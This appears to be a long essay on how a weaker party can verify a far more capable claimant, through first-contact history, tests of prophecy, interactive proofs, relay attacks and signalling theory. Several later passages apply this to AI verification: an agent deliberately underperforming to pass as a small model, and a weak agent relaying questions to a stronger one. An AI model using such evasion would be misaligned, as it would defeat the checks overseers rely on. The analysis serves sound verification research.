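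A better witness is Álvar Núñez Cabeza de Vaca, who survived a failed expedition to Florida and spent 1528 to 1536 walking across the south of what is now the United States and into Mexico. He depended on the people he met, so he had good reason to learn what they meant. They told him that he came from the sky. They said the same of sacred gourds they found floating in rivers, and he explained that they said it of anything whose origin they did not know. This explanation appeared in the first edition of his account, in 1542, but not in the second, in 1555. Griffiths speculates that somebody cut it because it undermined the idea of natives longing for Christianity.

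If Cabeza de Vaca was right, people who said the strangers were "from the sky" meant that they did not know where the strangers came from.

### How hosts tested the strangers

Some Spaniards claimed divine origin, and their hosts questioned them about it. In 1540 Hernando de Alarcón was sailing up the Colorado River for the Viceroy of Mexico. He learned by signs that the people there revered the sun, so he told them the sun had sent him. One man asked how the sun could send anybody, since it was high in the sky, never stood still and had never sent anyone before. Alarcón answered that it came close to the earth at dawn and dusk, and had made him there. When the man asked why he hadn't come sooner to stop their wars, Alarcón said he had been a child at the time. By Alarcón's account, the man then accepted him and urged the others to make him their lord.

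These were sensible questions, but they failed because they tested only whether the story was consistent, and Alarcón could invent an answer to each as it came. He had also chosen a claim his hosts were ready to believe. He gave a false account of his mandate too, saying he had come as a brother to bring peace when his task was probably to pacify them so that Spaniards could exploit them more easily. The only record of the conversation is his own, which survives in an Italian version from 1556, so he may have exaggerated how readily his questioner gave in.

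Hernando de Soto, whose expedition had been plundering its way across the American south-east since 1539, sent a chief named Quigaltum a message saying that he was the son of the sun and expected obedience and gifts. Quigaltum replied that he would believe it if Soto dried up the great river, the Mississippi. He added that he was not in the habit of visiting people, and that Soto was welcome to come to him in peace or in war. The test was a good one because Quigaltum chose it himself and Soto could not pass it with words alone.

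Soto died soon afterwards. His men sank the body in the river to hide that he was mortal, and told the chief of Guachoya, a neighbour of Quigaltum's, that their commander had gone to the sky for a few days to talk to the gods. The chief evidently did not believe them, because he ordered two young men killed to keep Soto company, as was customary when a chief died.

Others judged the strangers by their record. The chief of Ocale in Florida told Soto that he knew from earlier Spaniards what Soto's men were like, and called them vagabonds who lived by robbing and murdering people who had done them no harm. In what is now Colombia, the leader Tundama told a Spanish captain in 1539 that his people now knew the Spaniards were neither immortal nor descended from the sun. Both men relied on other people's experience of Spaniards, which the Spaniards in front of them could not alter.

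Testimony from a captive was weaker evidence. After Soto seized the chief Aguacaleyquen, Aguacaleyquen sent word to another chief that the Spaniards were sons of the sun and the moon and that it was useless to fight them. The other chief dismissed the message because Aguacaleyquen was now the Spaniards' slave, and added that people who went about killing and robbing were more likely to be demons. Griffiths finds that in many of the records, talk of sons of gods follows a defeat and expresses submission. Such talk is therefore very weak evidence of what the speaker had concluded from watching the Spaniards.

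Historians disagree about whether hosts were ever in awe of the strangers. James Axtell thinks that Native Americans often saw them first as generous gods, but soon as dangerous spirits and then as ordinary enemies. Griffiths thinks they were practical from the start, and could believe that a man had unusual spiritual power while still asking what he wanted and whether he could be beaten. The early colonies fit Griffiths's view better, since local people drove out the first Spanish settlement on the mainland within three months of its founding in 1502. But the two views are hard to tell apart, because awe that lasted a week might not appear in the documents.

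The Aztecs had a harder time checking Cortés's mandate than checking whether the Spaniards were gods. He claimed to act for the King of Spain, but he had sailed from Cuba without the governor's permission and was legally a traitor. Moctezuma had no one in Spain to ask. In the spring of 1520, a larger Spanish force under Pánfilo de Narváez landed on the coast with orders to arrest Cortés, and the Aztecs learned of it and planned to take advantage of the split. Townsend thinks Cortés put Moctezuma in irons only then, and later backdated the arrest by several months in his letters. Because Narváez also claimed to have authority, his arrival gave the Aztecs information that Cortés would never have volunteered. But they could not have arranged for a rival to come, and Narváez came too late to help them much.

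### Where the comparison with a more capable mind fails

Almost all of these records come from the visitors, many of whom had something to gain. Cortés could not admit to his king that he had spent months in the Aztec capital as a guest. The king could lawfully annex only lands that submitted freely or that he won in a just war, so Cortés needed his account to show Moctezuma swearing loyalty before the fighting began. The speeches that chroniclers gave to chiefs are also doubtful. Quigaltum's reply comes from an account published in 1557 by an anonymous Portuguese member of Soto's expedition. It may preserve the sense of what the chief said, but is unlikely to preserve his exact words. The Hawaiian scholar Lilikalā Kame‘eleihiwa, reviewing Obeyesekere's book, remarked that most Hawaiians find Cook rather uninteresting, which suggests that the literature reflects other people's questions more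 than theirs.

The cases show that people can reason well about strangers and judge their intentions without understanding their powers or being able to build what they build. The Aztecs could not make steel or guns, but Townsend argues that they recognised the gap quickly and responded to it intelligently. Their allies and enemies chose sides for reasons a European diplomat would have understood.

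It is much less clear that this would carry over to a mind far more capable than any human. Both sides at first contact were human, and the hosts learned much about the visitors because of it. The Spaniards got hungry, fell sick and died, which is why Soto's men had to hide his body. In Moctezuma's capital, about five hundred Spaniards lived among a quarter of a million people who supplied all their food and could watch everything they did. When the city stopped feeding them, their horses ate the straw mats off the floors. A claimant that has no body and needs nothing from the verifier provides no such evidence.

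The European visitors had better ships and weapons than their hosts, but they were no better at understanding what they saw or how other people thought. Columbus decided that the mouth of the Orinoco lay near the Garden of Eden, and the governor of Cuba told Cortés to look out for dog-headed people. Vasco da Gama, arriving in India in 1498, mistook an image of a Hindu goddess for the Virgin Mary. In his *Conclusion* (2024), Griffiths writes that both sides used reason and myth, and he rejects the old contrast between rational Europeans and superstitious natives.

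The strangers knew little about their hosts when they arrived, which kept their deceptions crude. Cook may have fitted a Hawaiian story, but only by accident. Alarcón deliberately chose a story to fit his hosts' beliefs after a few days of sign language, and he seems to have persuaded at least one careful questioner. A claimant that already knew its hosts' language, beliefs and likely objections could choose its story before it arrived. It might also have met neighbouring peoples first and shaped what they passed on. Quigaltum's test would still expose a claimant that could not dry up the river. If the claimant could, Quigaltum would have learned something about its power, but philosophers and theologians have long argued, in the case of miracles, about whether such a feat should also convince him that the sun had sent it.

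## What have philosophers said about proving that a message comes from God?

Ancient Israelites faced a problem like Quigaltum's whenever a prophet said that God had spoken to him, and the Bible gives two tests for such a claim. Later philosophers asked how much any test could prove.

### The prediction test and the content test

In Deuteronomy 18:20–22, Moses tells the Israelites that if a prophet speaks in God's name and what he foretells does not happen, the message did not come from God. The prophet spoke presumptuously, and they need not fear him. As Moses states it, the test does not prove that a prophet is genuine when his prediction comes true, since it might have been a lucky guess. Jeremiah goes further, saying that people will know God has sent a prophet of peace once the peace arrives (Jeremiah 28:9).

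Deuteronomy 13:1–5 deals with a harder case, in which a prophet foretells a wonder, it happens, and he then urges people to follow other gods. Moses forbids the Israelites to listen, because God is testing whether they love him.

This second test concerns the content of the prophet's message. He has already shown his power, so only what he asks people to do can count against him. The ESV Reformation Study Bible, a Protestant edition with commentary, explains that no true prophet could advance a false religion, however impressive his credentials. A deceiver therefore can't pass the test by performing a bigger wonder.

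But the Israelites can apply this test only because they already accept an earlier message as God's. That message is their trust root, and the test can't show that it was genuine. The test also doesn't catch a deceiver who preaches the accepted religion but lies about something else, such as whom God wants as king.

### Hobbes on other people's revelations

In Part III of *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes considers a man who says that God has spoken to him. Hobbes holds that God speaks to people either directly or through someone he has spoken to directly. A person who hears God directly may understand well enough what happened, but everyone else has only his report, and Hobbes thinks an ordinary explanation is always available. A man who says God spoke to him in a dream is saying only that he dreamed God spoke to him. Hobbes treats visions and voices as dreams between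 sleeping and waking, and inspiration as a strong desire to speak, or a high opinion of oneself, for which the man can find no natural cause. Like anyone, the man may also be mistaken or lying. Hobbes concludes that God can speak in any of these ways, but nobody else has a duty to believe he has. A sovereign can forbid people to contradict the claim but can't make them believe it.

Even prophets could not reliably tell whether another prophet's message came from God. Hobbes cites a king of Israel who consulted 400 prophets about a war, only one of whom, Micaiah, was genuine. He also cites a true prophet, confirmed by two miracles, who believed an older prophet's false claim to bring him a message from God.

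Hobbes says a true prophet must show both of Deuteronomy's marks together, by performing a miracle and by teaching in agreement with the established religion. He requires both because Pharaoh's sorcerers also performed great miracles, and anyone can repeat sound teaching. He also tightens the prediction test by requiring the event to happen at once or soon, since listeners can't catch out a prophet who gives no date or a date after their deaths. Hobbes believed that miracles had ceased, so in his view nobody alive could show both marks, and Christians should rely on Scripture and careful reasoning.

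The weak point in Hobbes's argument is his reading of the content test. He argues that God ruled Israel through Moses, so "revolt from the Lord your God" means revolt from the king. A ruler who had corrupted the religion could then condemn any prophet who came to correct it, whatever miracles the prophet performed.

### Hume on witnesses to miracles

A century later, David Hume asked in *Of Miracles* (1748) whether reports of miracles could support a religion at all. He assumed that a wise person proportions belief to the evidence. People trust testimony because experience has shown that it usually matches the facts. But a miracle violates a law of nature, and uniform experience supports such laws, so the evidence against a miracle is as strong as evidence from experience can be. Testimony can therefore establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event. If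 someone told Hume that a dead man had come back to life, he would ask whether that was more likely than the speaker being deceived or lying.

The odds rule gives a rough version of this. Suppose the odds against an event are a million to one, and a witness is a thousand times more likely to report it if it happened than if it didn't. After hearing the report, a listener should still put the odds at a thousand to one against. Three independent witnesses of the same quality would bring the odds to a thousand to one in favour. So Hume's maxim doesn't rule out believing in miracles, but whether a listener should believe in one depends largely on how reliable and independent the witnesses are.

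In the second half of "Of Miracles", Hume argues that people enjoy wonders too much to examine them carefully, that religious believers may lie for a cause they think holy, and that impostors do best where nobody is equipped to expose them. He adds that reports of miracles in rival religions count against each other. The Roman historian Tacitus reports that the emperor Vespasian cured a blind man with his spittle, after the god Serapis had told the man to go to him. Hume thinks the evidence for this cure could hardly be better, but he still calls the story an obvious falsehood.

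Hume says that if writers in every language and travellers from every country agreed that the whole earth was dark for eight days from 1 January 1600, philosophers should accept it and look for the cause. But if every historian of England agreed that Queen Elizabeth died on that day, reappeared after a month in her grave and reigned for three more years, he would conclude that someone had faked her death. If people used her return to support a new religion, he would reject the story without further examination. He concludes that no human testimony can prove a miracle well enough to make it the foundation of a religion. He says the same of prophecy, since foretelling the future is evidence of a divine mission only if humans can't do it.

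Philosophers still dispute what Hume meant and whether he was right, as Millican (2025) notes in *Weighing Up Hume’s ‘Of Miracles’*. Parsons, in *Hume on Miracles*, reads the argument as a defence of nonbelievers and stresses that it covers only miracles known solely from testimony, not those a person sees for herself.

In a footnote, Hume defines a miracle as a breach of a law of nature by God's will "or by the interposition of some invisible agent", so even a proven miracle might be the work of something other than God. This weakens his argument about rival religions. If lesser agents can work wonders, as Hobbes thought Pharaoh's sorcerers did, all the miracle reports could be true without any of them proving its religion.

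### Kant and Sartre on hearing the voice yourself

Immanuel Kant considered a person who hears the message directly. In Genesis, God orders Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac, and an angel stops Abraham as he raises the knife. Kant argued in *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798) that Abraham should have refused the order. *Three Perspectives on Abraham’s Defense against Kant’s Charge of Immoral Conduct* (Palmquist and Rudisill, 2009) divides Kant's reasoning into a theoretical part and a moral part.

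The theoretical part is that people learn about objects through their senses, which present only finite things, whereas God is infinite. So even if God spoke to someone, that person could never know that the speaker was God. Palmquist and Rudisill compare this to standing between two pairs of railway tracks, one a thousand miles long and the other endless. Both seem to run to a vanishing point, so nobody standing there could tell which was which.

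The moral part of Kant's argument relies on his view that Abraham can be certain that killing his innocent son is wrong. A morally perfect God would not command a wrong, so a voice that commands the killing is not God's, however majestic it sounds. Nica (2017), in *Modern Perspectives on Faith*, quotes the reply Kant wanted from Abraham: "That I ought not to kill my good son is quite certain". Kant thought Abraham should have added that he was not certain, and never could be, that the apparition was God, even if the voice rang down from the visible heavens.

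Kant's test, like the one in Deuteronomy 13, judges a message by its content, but it compares that content with the hearer's own conscience, so it needs no earlier revelation and could be applied to the first message anyone received. However, it can only reject messages because, as Nica points out, a command that seems good may still have come from a source other than God. On Palmquist and Rudisill's reading, Kant allows at most that a person may obey a voice in the faith that it is God's, provided it commands nothing immoral.

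Nica also objects that an all-powerful God could hide something good behind an apparent evil as easily as a demon could pass off evil as good, and in Genesis the killing never takes place. This weakens Kant's claim that the voice *cannot* be God's. It weakens his advice less, because Abraham can't see any hidden good when he has to decide, and a mistake would kill Isaac.

Søren Kierkegaard defended Abraham in *Fear and Trembling* (1843). In Nica's account, Kierkegaard holds that a person can have an absolute duty to God that overrides ethics, and that someone acting on this duty can't justify it or explain it to others. This view addresses Abraham's duty if God has spoken, but doesn't give him a way to find out whether God has.

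Jean-Paul Sartre's *Existentialism Is a Humanism* (1946) describes a woman with hallucinations who said that somebody kept telephoning her with orders. When her doctor asked who it was, she answered, "He says it is God." Sartre thinks no sign will ever settle whether a voice comes from heaven, hell, the hearer's own subconscious or an illness. Even if a real angel spoke to Abraham, the message might have been meant for someone else. Sartre concludes that the hearer has to decide what the voice is, and is responsible for that decision.

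Sartre is right that nobody else can make the decision, but some decisions are still more reasonable than others. The woman's history of hallucinations was good evidence that God was not on the telephone. Sartre was mainly interested in moral responsibility, and he used the angel to illustrate what it is like to choose without proof.

### What if a lesser being could produce every sign?

In *Shermer's Last Law*, the science writer Michael Shermer (2002) proposed that "Any sufficiently advanced extraterrestrial intelligence is indistinguishable from God." Western religions typically describe God as all-knowing and all-powerful. Technology changes much faster than living things evolve, so any extraterrestrials we met would probably be far ahead of us, perhaps by a million years. Humans have so little knowledge and power by comparison that they couldn't tell whether such a being's were unlimited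 or just very great. The million years is a guess, but the conclusion requires only that such a being could exist. Shermer's reasoning is close to the theoretical part of Kant's, with an extraterrestrial in place of the very long railway.

If a lesser being could produce every sign that God could, and would be just as likely to do so, the likelihood ratio between the two is 1, so a sign can't change how likely the message is to have come from God rather than the lesser being. It may still rule out an ordinary human impostor. A more spectacular sign helps only if the listener knows that no lesser being could perform it, which requires knowing the limits of every lesser being.

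The biologist Jerry Coyne accepts that aliens might be behind an apparent miracle but says he could still be persuaded that a god exists. In a passage that Shermer quotes in *God, ET, and the Supernatural* (2012), Coyne says he would hold this belief provisionally and change his mind if further evidence pointed to aliens. Scientists treat other conclusions the same way, and this approach is more useful than refusing to form any opinion. However, it offers little protection against a deceiver skilled enough to leave no such evidence.

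In a later column, Shermer went further and argued that any being we could detect would have to be natural, so a search for God could find only an advanced extraterrestrial. This argument is less convincing because it settles the matter largely by definition. Believers in miracles hold that a supernatural God causes events that people can see, and Shermer needs a separate argument that this is impossible.

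His law also leaves out goodness, which most Western believers attribute to God along with knowledge and power. Goodness is hard to use as a sign that a being is God, because a lesser being could behave well for as long as that suited it. God's goodness might still seem to guarantee that the real God, once identified, would tell the truth.

### Could God have a good reason to lie?

Erik Wielenberg challenged that guarantee with an argument that grew out of a debate about suffering. Some philosophers argue that because nobody can find a justification for some suffering, it probably has none, and that a good and all-powerful God would not allow such suffering. "Sceptical theists" reply that our failure to find a reason doesn't show that there probably isn't one, because human knowledge of goods and evils, and of how they depend on each other, may be very incomplete. Secular Frontier's *Erik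 Wielenberg’s argument re sceptical theism defended and developed* (2014) explains that, on this view, people can't assign a high, low or middling probability to the claim that God lacks a reason.

Wielenberg (2010), in *Sceptical theism and divine lies*, applies the same reasoning to what God says. In outline, the argument runs:

1. If sceptical theism is right, our failure to see a reason that would justify God in doing something doesn't entitle us to conclude that he has none.
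2. A good reason can sometimes justify a lie.
3. So, for all we know, God has a good reason, beyond our understanding, to tell us something false.
4. So nobody can know that a claim is true solely because God has said it.

The listener in this argument may be completely certain that God is speaking and still doubt whether to believe him. Parents sometimes lie to children for their own good, as the father does in *Life Is Beautiful*, a film Wielenberg cites. The gap between God and a human is far greater than that between a parent and a child.

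Wielenberg concludes that sceptical theists must either accept doubt about God's word or give up their answer to the argument from suffering. Accepting the doubt is a problem for any religion that teaches things people can learn only from God, such as a promise of eternal life.

One traditional answer is that a perfect being can't deceive. When a critic pressed René Descartes on this, he replied that an intention to deceive would be a contradiction in God. Wielenberg finds the reply disappointing because Descartes gives no argument for it. If some lies are kind and right, Descartes needs to show why a perfect being would never tell one.

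Aaron Segal (2011), in *Sceptical theism and divine truths*, denies that the two cases are parallel. He holds that Wielenberg's argument is less plausible than the sceptical theists' own, so they can keep theirs and reject his. This requires a relevant difference between allowing suffering and telling lies. One candidate is that God would be telling the lie himself but might only be permitting the suffering, so a lie could need a stronger justification. But sceptical theists say they can't estimate what reasons God has, which makes it hard for them to insist that none would justify a lie.

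Justin McBrayer and Philip Swenson concede that God might lie but think the consequences are less alarming than they look. In the passage quoted in Secular Frontier's *Wielenberg’s Divine Lies, and McBrayer and Swenson’s response* (2013), they argue that God would tell only the truth if other things were equal, and that sceptical theism rules out only judgements that take everything into account. But a listener needs to know whether other things *are* equal in the case at hand, and sceptical theists say people can't judge that. A good God would also prevent suffering if other things were equal. If the first presumption is strong enough to justify trusting God's word, the second should be strong enough to make suffering evidence against God. The Secular Frontier post therefore accuses sceptical theists who doubt only one of these presumptions of being inconsistent and partisan.

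Doubt about God's reasons also undermines Kant's test. Kant gave Abraham only one ground for being sure that the voice wasn't God's: the command was plainly wrong. A sceptical theist accepts that a command that looks plainly wrong may have a justification beyond human understanding, so he couldn't conclude from its apparent wrongness that the voice isn't God's.

A believer could point instead to a record of statements that turned out to be true, as in Deuteronomy 18. Such a record is good evidence about further statements of the same kind, but much weaker evidence about statements nobody can check, because a speaker with a reason to deceive people about the afterlife could still tell the truth about everything people can test. Wielenberg's conclusion is limited to what people know solely on God's word.

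## What can a weaker party check about a much stronger one without trusting it?

Wielenberg's believer has only the speaker's word to go on. A listener who can ask questions can test some claims, even when the speaker is far more capable and may be lying. Computer scientists have studied such tests, called interactive proofs, since the 1980s.

### The two-ball test

Suppose a colour-blind verifier has two balls that look the same to him, and a claimant says that one is red and the other green. The verifier can't see whether this is true, but he can check it:

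1. He holds up one ball in each hand, lets the claimant look, and puts his hands behind his back.
2. He secretly tosses a coin. On heads he swaps the balls, and on tails he keeps them as they were.
3. He holds the balls up again and asks the claimant whether he swapped them.
4. He compares the answer with what he did and starts another round.

If the colours differ, a claimant with normal sight gets every round right. If the balls are the same colour, they look the same after a swap as before it, so a bluffer has to guess. The chance of guessing every round right is 1/2 for one round, 1/4 for two, and 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million, for 20. More computing power doesn't improve these odds, because nothing the bluffer can see shows whether the balls were swapped. To check the answers, the verifier only needs to remember whether he swapped them.

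*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) describes a mathematical version in which the wizard Merlin has unlimited computing power and King Arthur doesn't trust him. Merlin says that two networks, each with about 10,000 points, are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. Arthur could never try every relabelling, so he secretly picks one of the networks, shuffles its labels and asks Merlin which one it was. If the networks are the same, the shuffled copy could have come from either, and even Merlin has to guess.

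The test assumes that the claimant has no physical way to discover the verifier's random choice. As Aaronson points out, if Merlin could look into Arthur's study and see which network he picked, he could answer every challenge correctly whether or not his claim was true. A very capable claimant is more likely to defeat the test this way than by luck. It might learn the result of the coin toss from the verifier's face, or predict the result if the verifier used a poor random number generator instead of a coin. If the verifier is a program running on a machine that the claimant controls, it can't keep its choices secret, so it can't use this test.

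Arthur also can't use a record of the session to convince anyone else. Merlin's answers only identify the network Arthur picked, which Arthur already knew, and the two could have agreed on the questions and answers beforehand. Anyone else who doubts Merlin has to test him too, or trust Arthur.

### What IP = PSPACE allows

Interactive proofs can settle many questions besides the colours of balls. IP is the set of yes-or-no problems in which an all-powerful claimant can convince a verifier who has limited time and can toss coins. The number of steps the verifier takes can grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The verifier must accept a true claim more than two-thirds of the time if the claimant does its best, and a false claim at most one-third of the time whatever the claimant does. Repeating the test makes both kinds of error as rare as the verifier likes.

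PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes. A computer can reuse memory but not time, so a calculation that fits in a modest memory might run for longer than the age of the universe. Shamir (1992), in *IP = PSPACE*, proved that PSPACE is the same set as IP, so a verifier could still check the result quickly by questioning someone who had done the calculation.

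*Quantum Complexity Theory* (Aaronson, 2008) gives the example of a super-intelligent alien who could convince us that White can always win at chess. (The theorem strictly applies to chess on larger and larger boards with a limit on the number of moves.) Without having to follow the alien's analysis, we would turn chess into a different game, played with polynomials, in which random moves are the best strategy for our side. If the alien beats random moves, it could beat any player.

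In a simpler case from the same lecture, a claimant says that no setting of 40 on-off switches meets a long list of conditions. Checking this directly would mean trying about 1.1 trillion settings. Instead, the verifier turns the conditions into a polynomial, an expression made of additions and multiplications, that equals 1 for any setting that meets them all and 0 for every other setting. The claim is now that the polynomial's values across all settings add up to 0. At each step of the arithmetic, both sides keep only the remainder after dividing by a prime larger than the number of settings.

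1. The claimant adds up the values over the last 39 switches and sends the result, a polynomial in the first switch alone.
2. The verifier checks that this polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to 0.
3. He picks a random number from the whole range, well beyond 0 and 1, and puts it in place of the first switch. The claimant must now show that the remaining values add up to what its own polynomial gives at that number, and they move on to the second switch.
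4. After 40 rounds every switch has a number. The verifier calculates the original polynomial at this one point and compares the result with the claimant's.

If the true total isn't 0, the claimant has to send a false polynomial in the first round. Two different polynomials of degree 100 or less can agree at no more than 100 points, and the verifier chooses from over a trillion. So the false polynomial will almost certainly be wrong at the number he picks, and the claimant will have to lie again in the next round to support it. In the end it has to lie about a value that the verifier can calculate for himself. The claimant's chance of escaping detection through all 40 rounds is below 1 in 270 million.

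A verifier can check claims beyond PSPACE by questioning two all-powerful claimants who can't communicate, much as police question suspects in separate cells. Aaronson notes that some of these tests fail if the claimants share entangled quantum particles, which let them coordinate their answers without sending a message. With very capable claimants, the harder problem would be making sure that they are separate and did not agree in advance on a story that covers the questions.

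### An alien and a human

All these tests assume that the two sides speak the same language. In *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, Juba and Sudan (2007) asked what happens if they don't. In their model, an extraterrestrial called Alice makes contact with a human called Bob. Alice can solve any problem, while Bob is modelled as an ordinary computer program with limited time. Bob wants the answer to a hard yes-or-no question, such as whether his computer has a virus.

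| | Bob can trust Alice | Bob can't trust Alice |
|---|---|---|
| They share a language | Any problem | PSPACE |
| They share no language | PSPACE | PSPACE |

Suppose Bob is the weaker party and Alice the much stronger one. If Bob trusts Alice and they share a language, he can ask her and accept her answer. If he doesn't trust her, he needs an interactive proof, which lets him settle exactly the problems in PSPACE. Juba and Sudan found that he reaches the same limit if Alice is willing to help but he doesn't understand her.

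Bob tries every possible way of interpreting Alice, one after another. Under each interpretation, he treats her replies as a claimant's answers in an interactive proof. If they make no sense as a proof, he moves on to the next interpretation, until he reaches one that works and the proof succeeds. He is very unlikely to accept a wrong answer at any stage, because a misread reply is no better at supporting a false claim than a deliberate lie.

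For problems outside PSPACE, Bob has no such check. Juba and Sudan show that, whatever method he uses, some helpful Alice will mislead him. She answers truthfully when questions come in the form she expects, but Bob asks in another form and draws a false conclusion from her replies. Although she hasn't lied, trusting her doesn't help Bob because he can't tell a good translation from a bad one. He has to be able to reject a false answer whether it comes from a liar or from his own misunderstanding, so in both cases he is limited to problems whose answers he can verify.

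The search can also take impractically long. Juba and Sudan imagine a family of Alices, each of whom ignores any message that doesn't begin with her password. Bob may need a million tries to find a password of 20 binary digits, and more than a billion billion for one of 60. They prove, under a standard assumption about hard problems, that no method avoids this kind of growth for every possible Alice. An interpreter Bob trusted could tell him the password.

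Even when the method succeeds, Bob may not know what Alice's words mean. If she used "left" for "right" and "clockwise" for "anticlockwise", their conversations might still make perfect sense to both. Bob knows only that his problem has been solved. Two later papers built a general theory on this idea. *Universal Semantic Communication II* (Juba and Sudan, 2009) argues that strangers can communicate without a common language if their goals are compatible and they can verify whether they have achieved them. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2009) uses the word "sensing" for a party's ability to check its progress towards a goal. Bob can sense whether Alice has helped him with a mathematical problem, but if he wants to learn which planet she comes from, nothing in their conversation lets him check the answer.

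### Why ability doesn't identify the speaker

A claimant who passes the two-ball test has shown that the balls differ and that it can tell them apart. Billions of people could pass the same test, so twenty correct answers don't support a claim that its name is Alice.

Juba and Sudan propose a test of intelligence that has the same limit. Alice sends Bob a puzzle he can't solve, and later sends the solution. This may convince him that he is dealing with an intelligent being rather than noise. But Alice can start from the solution and build the puzzle around it, so she needn't be more capable than Bob, and many other beings could pass the same test.

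Passing a test of ability shows that the claimant has at least that ability, but failing doesn't show that it lacks it, because the claimant may fail on purpose. Someone with normal sight can pretend to be colour-blind by guessing, but a colour-blind person can't pretend to see the difference for twenty rounds. A pass also doesn't distinguish between agents that all have the ability. Suppose a message is equally likely to have come from any of 1,000 agents, and 10 of them, including the one named as its sender, can pass a very hard test. If the claimant passes, the probability that it is the named sender rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. Repeating the test, or using a harder one that all ten can pass, leaves the probability at 1 in 10.

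This matters most when an agent claims to be weak. Suppose an agent claims to be a small customer-service model and then does badly on hard problems. A small model would do badly, but so would a much stronger agent pretending to be one. The verifier could look for slips in which the agent shows more ability than a small model should have, but finding none is only weak evidence for the claim, because a careful agent could avoid them. The agent's answers may also carry statistical traces of which model it is, but that is a different kind of evidence from its score.

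### Passing on someone else's answers

A claimant may not have the ability it displays. The mathematician John Conway described the basic trick in 1976, according to the survey *Security of Distance-Bounding* (2017). A beginner challenges two chess grandmasters to games by post, playing white against one and black against the other, and uses each grandmaster's moves against the other. The beginner is sure to win one game or draw both. Each grandmaster has faced a player of grandmaster strength but is mistaken about who it was.

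In 1987 Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio extended the idea to security checks. *Multichannel protocols to prevent relay attacks* (Stajano, Wong and Christianson, 2010) gives the example of a diner who pays a restaurant bill electronically while the owner's accomplice is buying a diamond in a jeweller's shop. The criminals pass the jeweller's challenge to the diner and the diner's reply back, so the diner unknowingly pays for the diamond. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the criminals never need to read the messages. Challenge and response doesn't prevent it either, because the reply is fresh and correct. The jeweller knows somebody with the right secret has answered, but not that this person is the customer in the shop.

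The usual defence is to time the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, which takes about 67 billionths of a second to go ten metres and back, so a fast enough reply shows that the holder of the secret is nearby. It doesn't show that the holder is the party in front of the verifier, so a relay between two neighbouring cash machines might still succeed.

Stajano and colleagues suggest adding something a go-between can't copy or transmit. In one of their examples, the verifier asks the claimant for a banknote, checks that it is genuine, and then asks for its serial number, protected with the secret she shares with the real customer. If there is a go-between, the real customer has handed over a different note somewhere else and will report that note's number, so the numbers won't match. The method works only if people at both ends check carefully for forged notes.

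Neither defence helps much with an AI agent on the internet. The agent has no banknote to hand over, and if it normally takes a second to reply, it has time to send the question round the world and get an answer back. A weak agent could therefore pass a test of great ability by forwarding the questions to a stronger one. The Turing test has the same weakness. Aaronson credits Shieber with observing that the test is a kind of interactive proof, and that it assumes the program isn't secretly consulting a human. Passing therefore shows at most that the claimant, or someone it can reach, has the ability.

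### When a costly sign separates genuine claimants from impostors

A sign can be useful even if impostors are able to fake it, provided that faking it costs them more than they would gain. Economists and biologists call this costly signalling. If being believed is worth the same amount to everyone, the sign separates the two groups when:

genuine claimant's cost < benefit of being believed < impostor's cost

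Suppose being believed is worth $100, and the sign is a long technical report that costs a genuine claimant $20 to produce.

| Impostor's cost | Genuine claimant's gain | Impostor's gain | Who sends the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | $80 | −$50 | Only genuine claimants |
| $90 | $80 | $10 | Both |
| $20 | $80 | $80 | Both |
| $5 | $80 | $95 | Both |

When an impostor's cost of writing the report falls from $150 to $90, the report no longer separates impostors from genuine claimants, even though it costs a genuine claimant only $20. The verifier can separate them again by asking for two reports, which cost a genuine claimant $40 and an impostor $180. This stops working once an impostor can also write a report for $20, because any demand large enough to deter impostors also deters genuine claimants. If an impostor's cost falls to $5, asking for more reports drives away genuine claimants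 first.

A very capable impostor is likely to be in the last row for anything that takes skill or effort. It may also have more to gain than the genuine party. A bank's real chief executive might put up with an hour's inconvenience to get an urgent payment approved, but impostors hoping to steal €95 million, as at Fideuram, would put up with far more. The burden on the impostor has to outweigh what the impostor stands to gain, and the verifier may not know how much that is.

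A sign is more robust if the difficulty of producing it depends on something other than skill. A digital signature takes the customer almost no effort and an impostor a great deal, because the bank had already linked the customer's key to the account.

### Why identity needs a link to the past

Without an earlier event of this kind, the genuine party may have no advantage. Maurer (1997), in *Information-Theoretically Secure Secret-Key Agreement by NOT Authenticated Public Discussion*, studied two people who want to agree on a secret key while an adversary with unlimited computing power controls every message between them. He proved that they can't do it securely if they start with no information in common. In the proof, the adversary follows exactly the steps that the genuine person would have followed. The person at the other end knows nothing that would tell them apart and is equally likely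 to accept either, so the likelihood ratio is 1 however long or clever the exchange is.

The two people can succeed if they have related information from the past. It doesn't have to be a secret key, or even identical. For instance, they might both have recorded a stream of random signals from a satellite, each with different errors. Their success depends on whether the adversary can use what she knows to produce a substitute that fits the verifier's information as well as the genuine person's does. If she can, Maurer calls the information "simulatable". Two friends' memories of a holiday work in roughly the same way, since they won't match exactly but a stranger would struggle to invent a version that fits.

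Boyd (1993), in *Security Architectures Using Formal Methods*, reached a similar conclusion about systems that pass cryptographic keys between users. If the system can now send a user something that only she can read, or receive something that only she could have written, one of these must have been possible at every earlier stage. In Boyd's example, everybody knows the public key of a central office but the users have no secrets of their own. Two users each send the office a new key, encrypted so that only the office can read it, and ask it to set up a private line between them. The office can keep their keys secret, but it can't tell who sent them. No sequence of messages would fix this. Somebody has to start the system by physical means, such as a trusted courier.

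These results rest on simplified models, but the reason behind them is general. To say who someone is, in the sense a bank cares about, is to say that this is the party who opened the account, trained the model or called last week. Such a claim is about the past, and an equally capable stranger could do anything the claimant does today. The verifier therefore needs something that connects the claimant to the earlier event:

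- **An earlier secret**, such as a key or a code word.
- **An unbroken record** of where the claimant has been since the event, such as a log of everyone who has had access to a machine. A single gap could be enough for someone to make a switch.
- **A trusted witness** who knew the claimant before and whom the claimant doesn't control. The verifier then has to be sure of the witness's identity, and needs a link to the witness's past as well.

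A complete stranger has none of these, so a verifier can't learn where the stranger came from by its performance alone. But the two can agree on a secret at their first meeting, which the verifier can use to recognize the stranger later. The people of Kaua'i could have agreed on a password with Cook in January 1778. If he had come back and given it, they would have had good reason to think he was the same man, but they still wouldn't have known whether he was Lono.

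## Can a model be recognised by how it answers?

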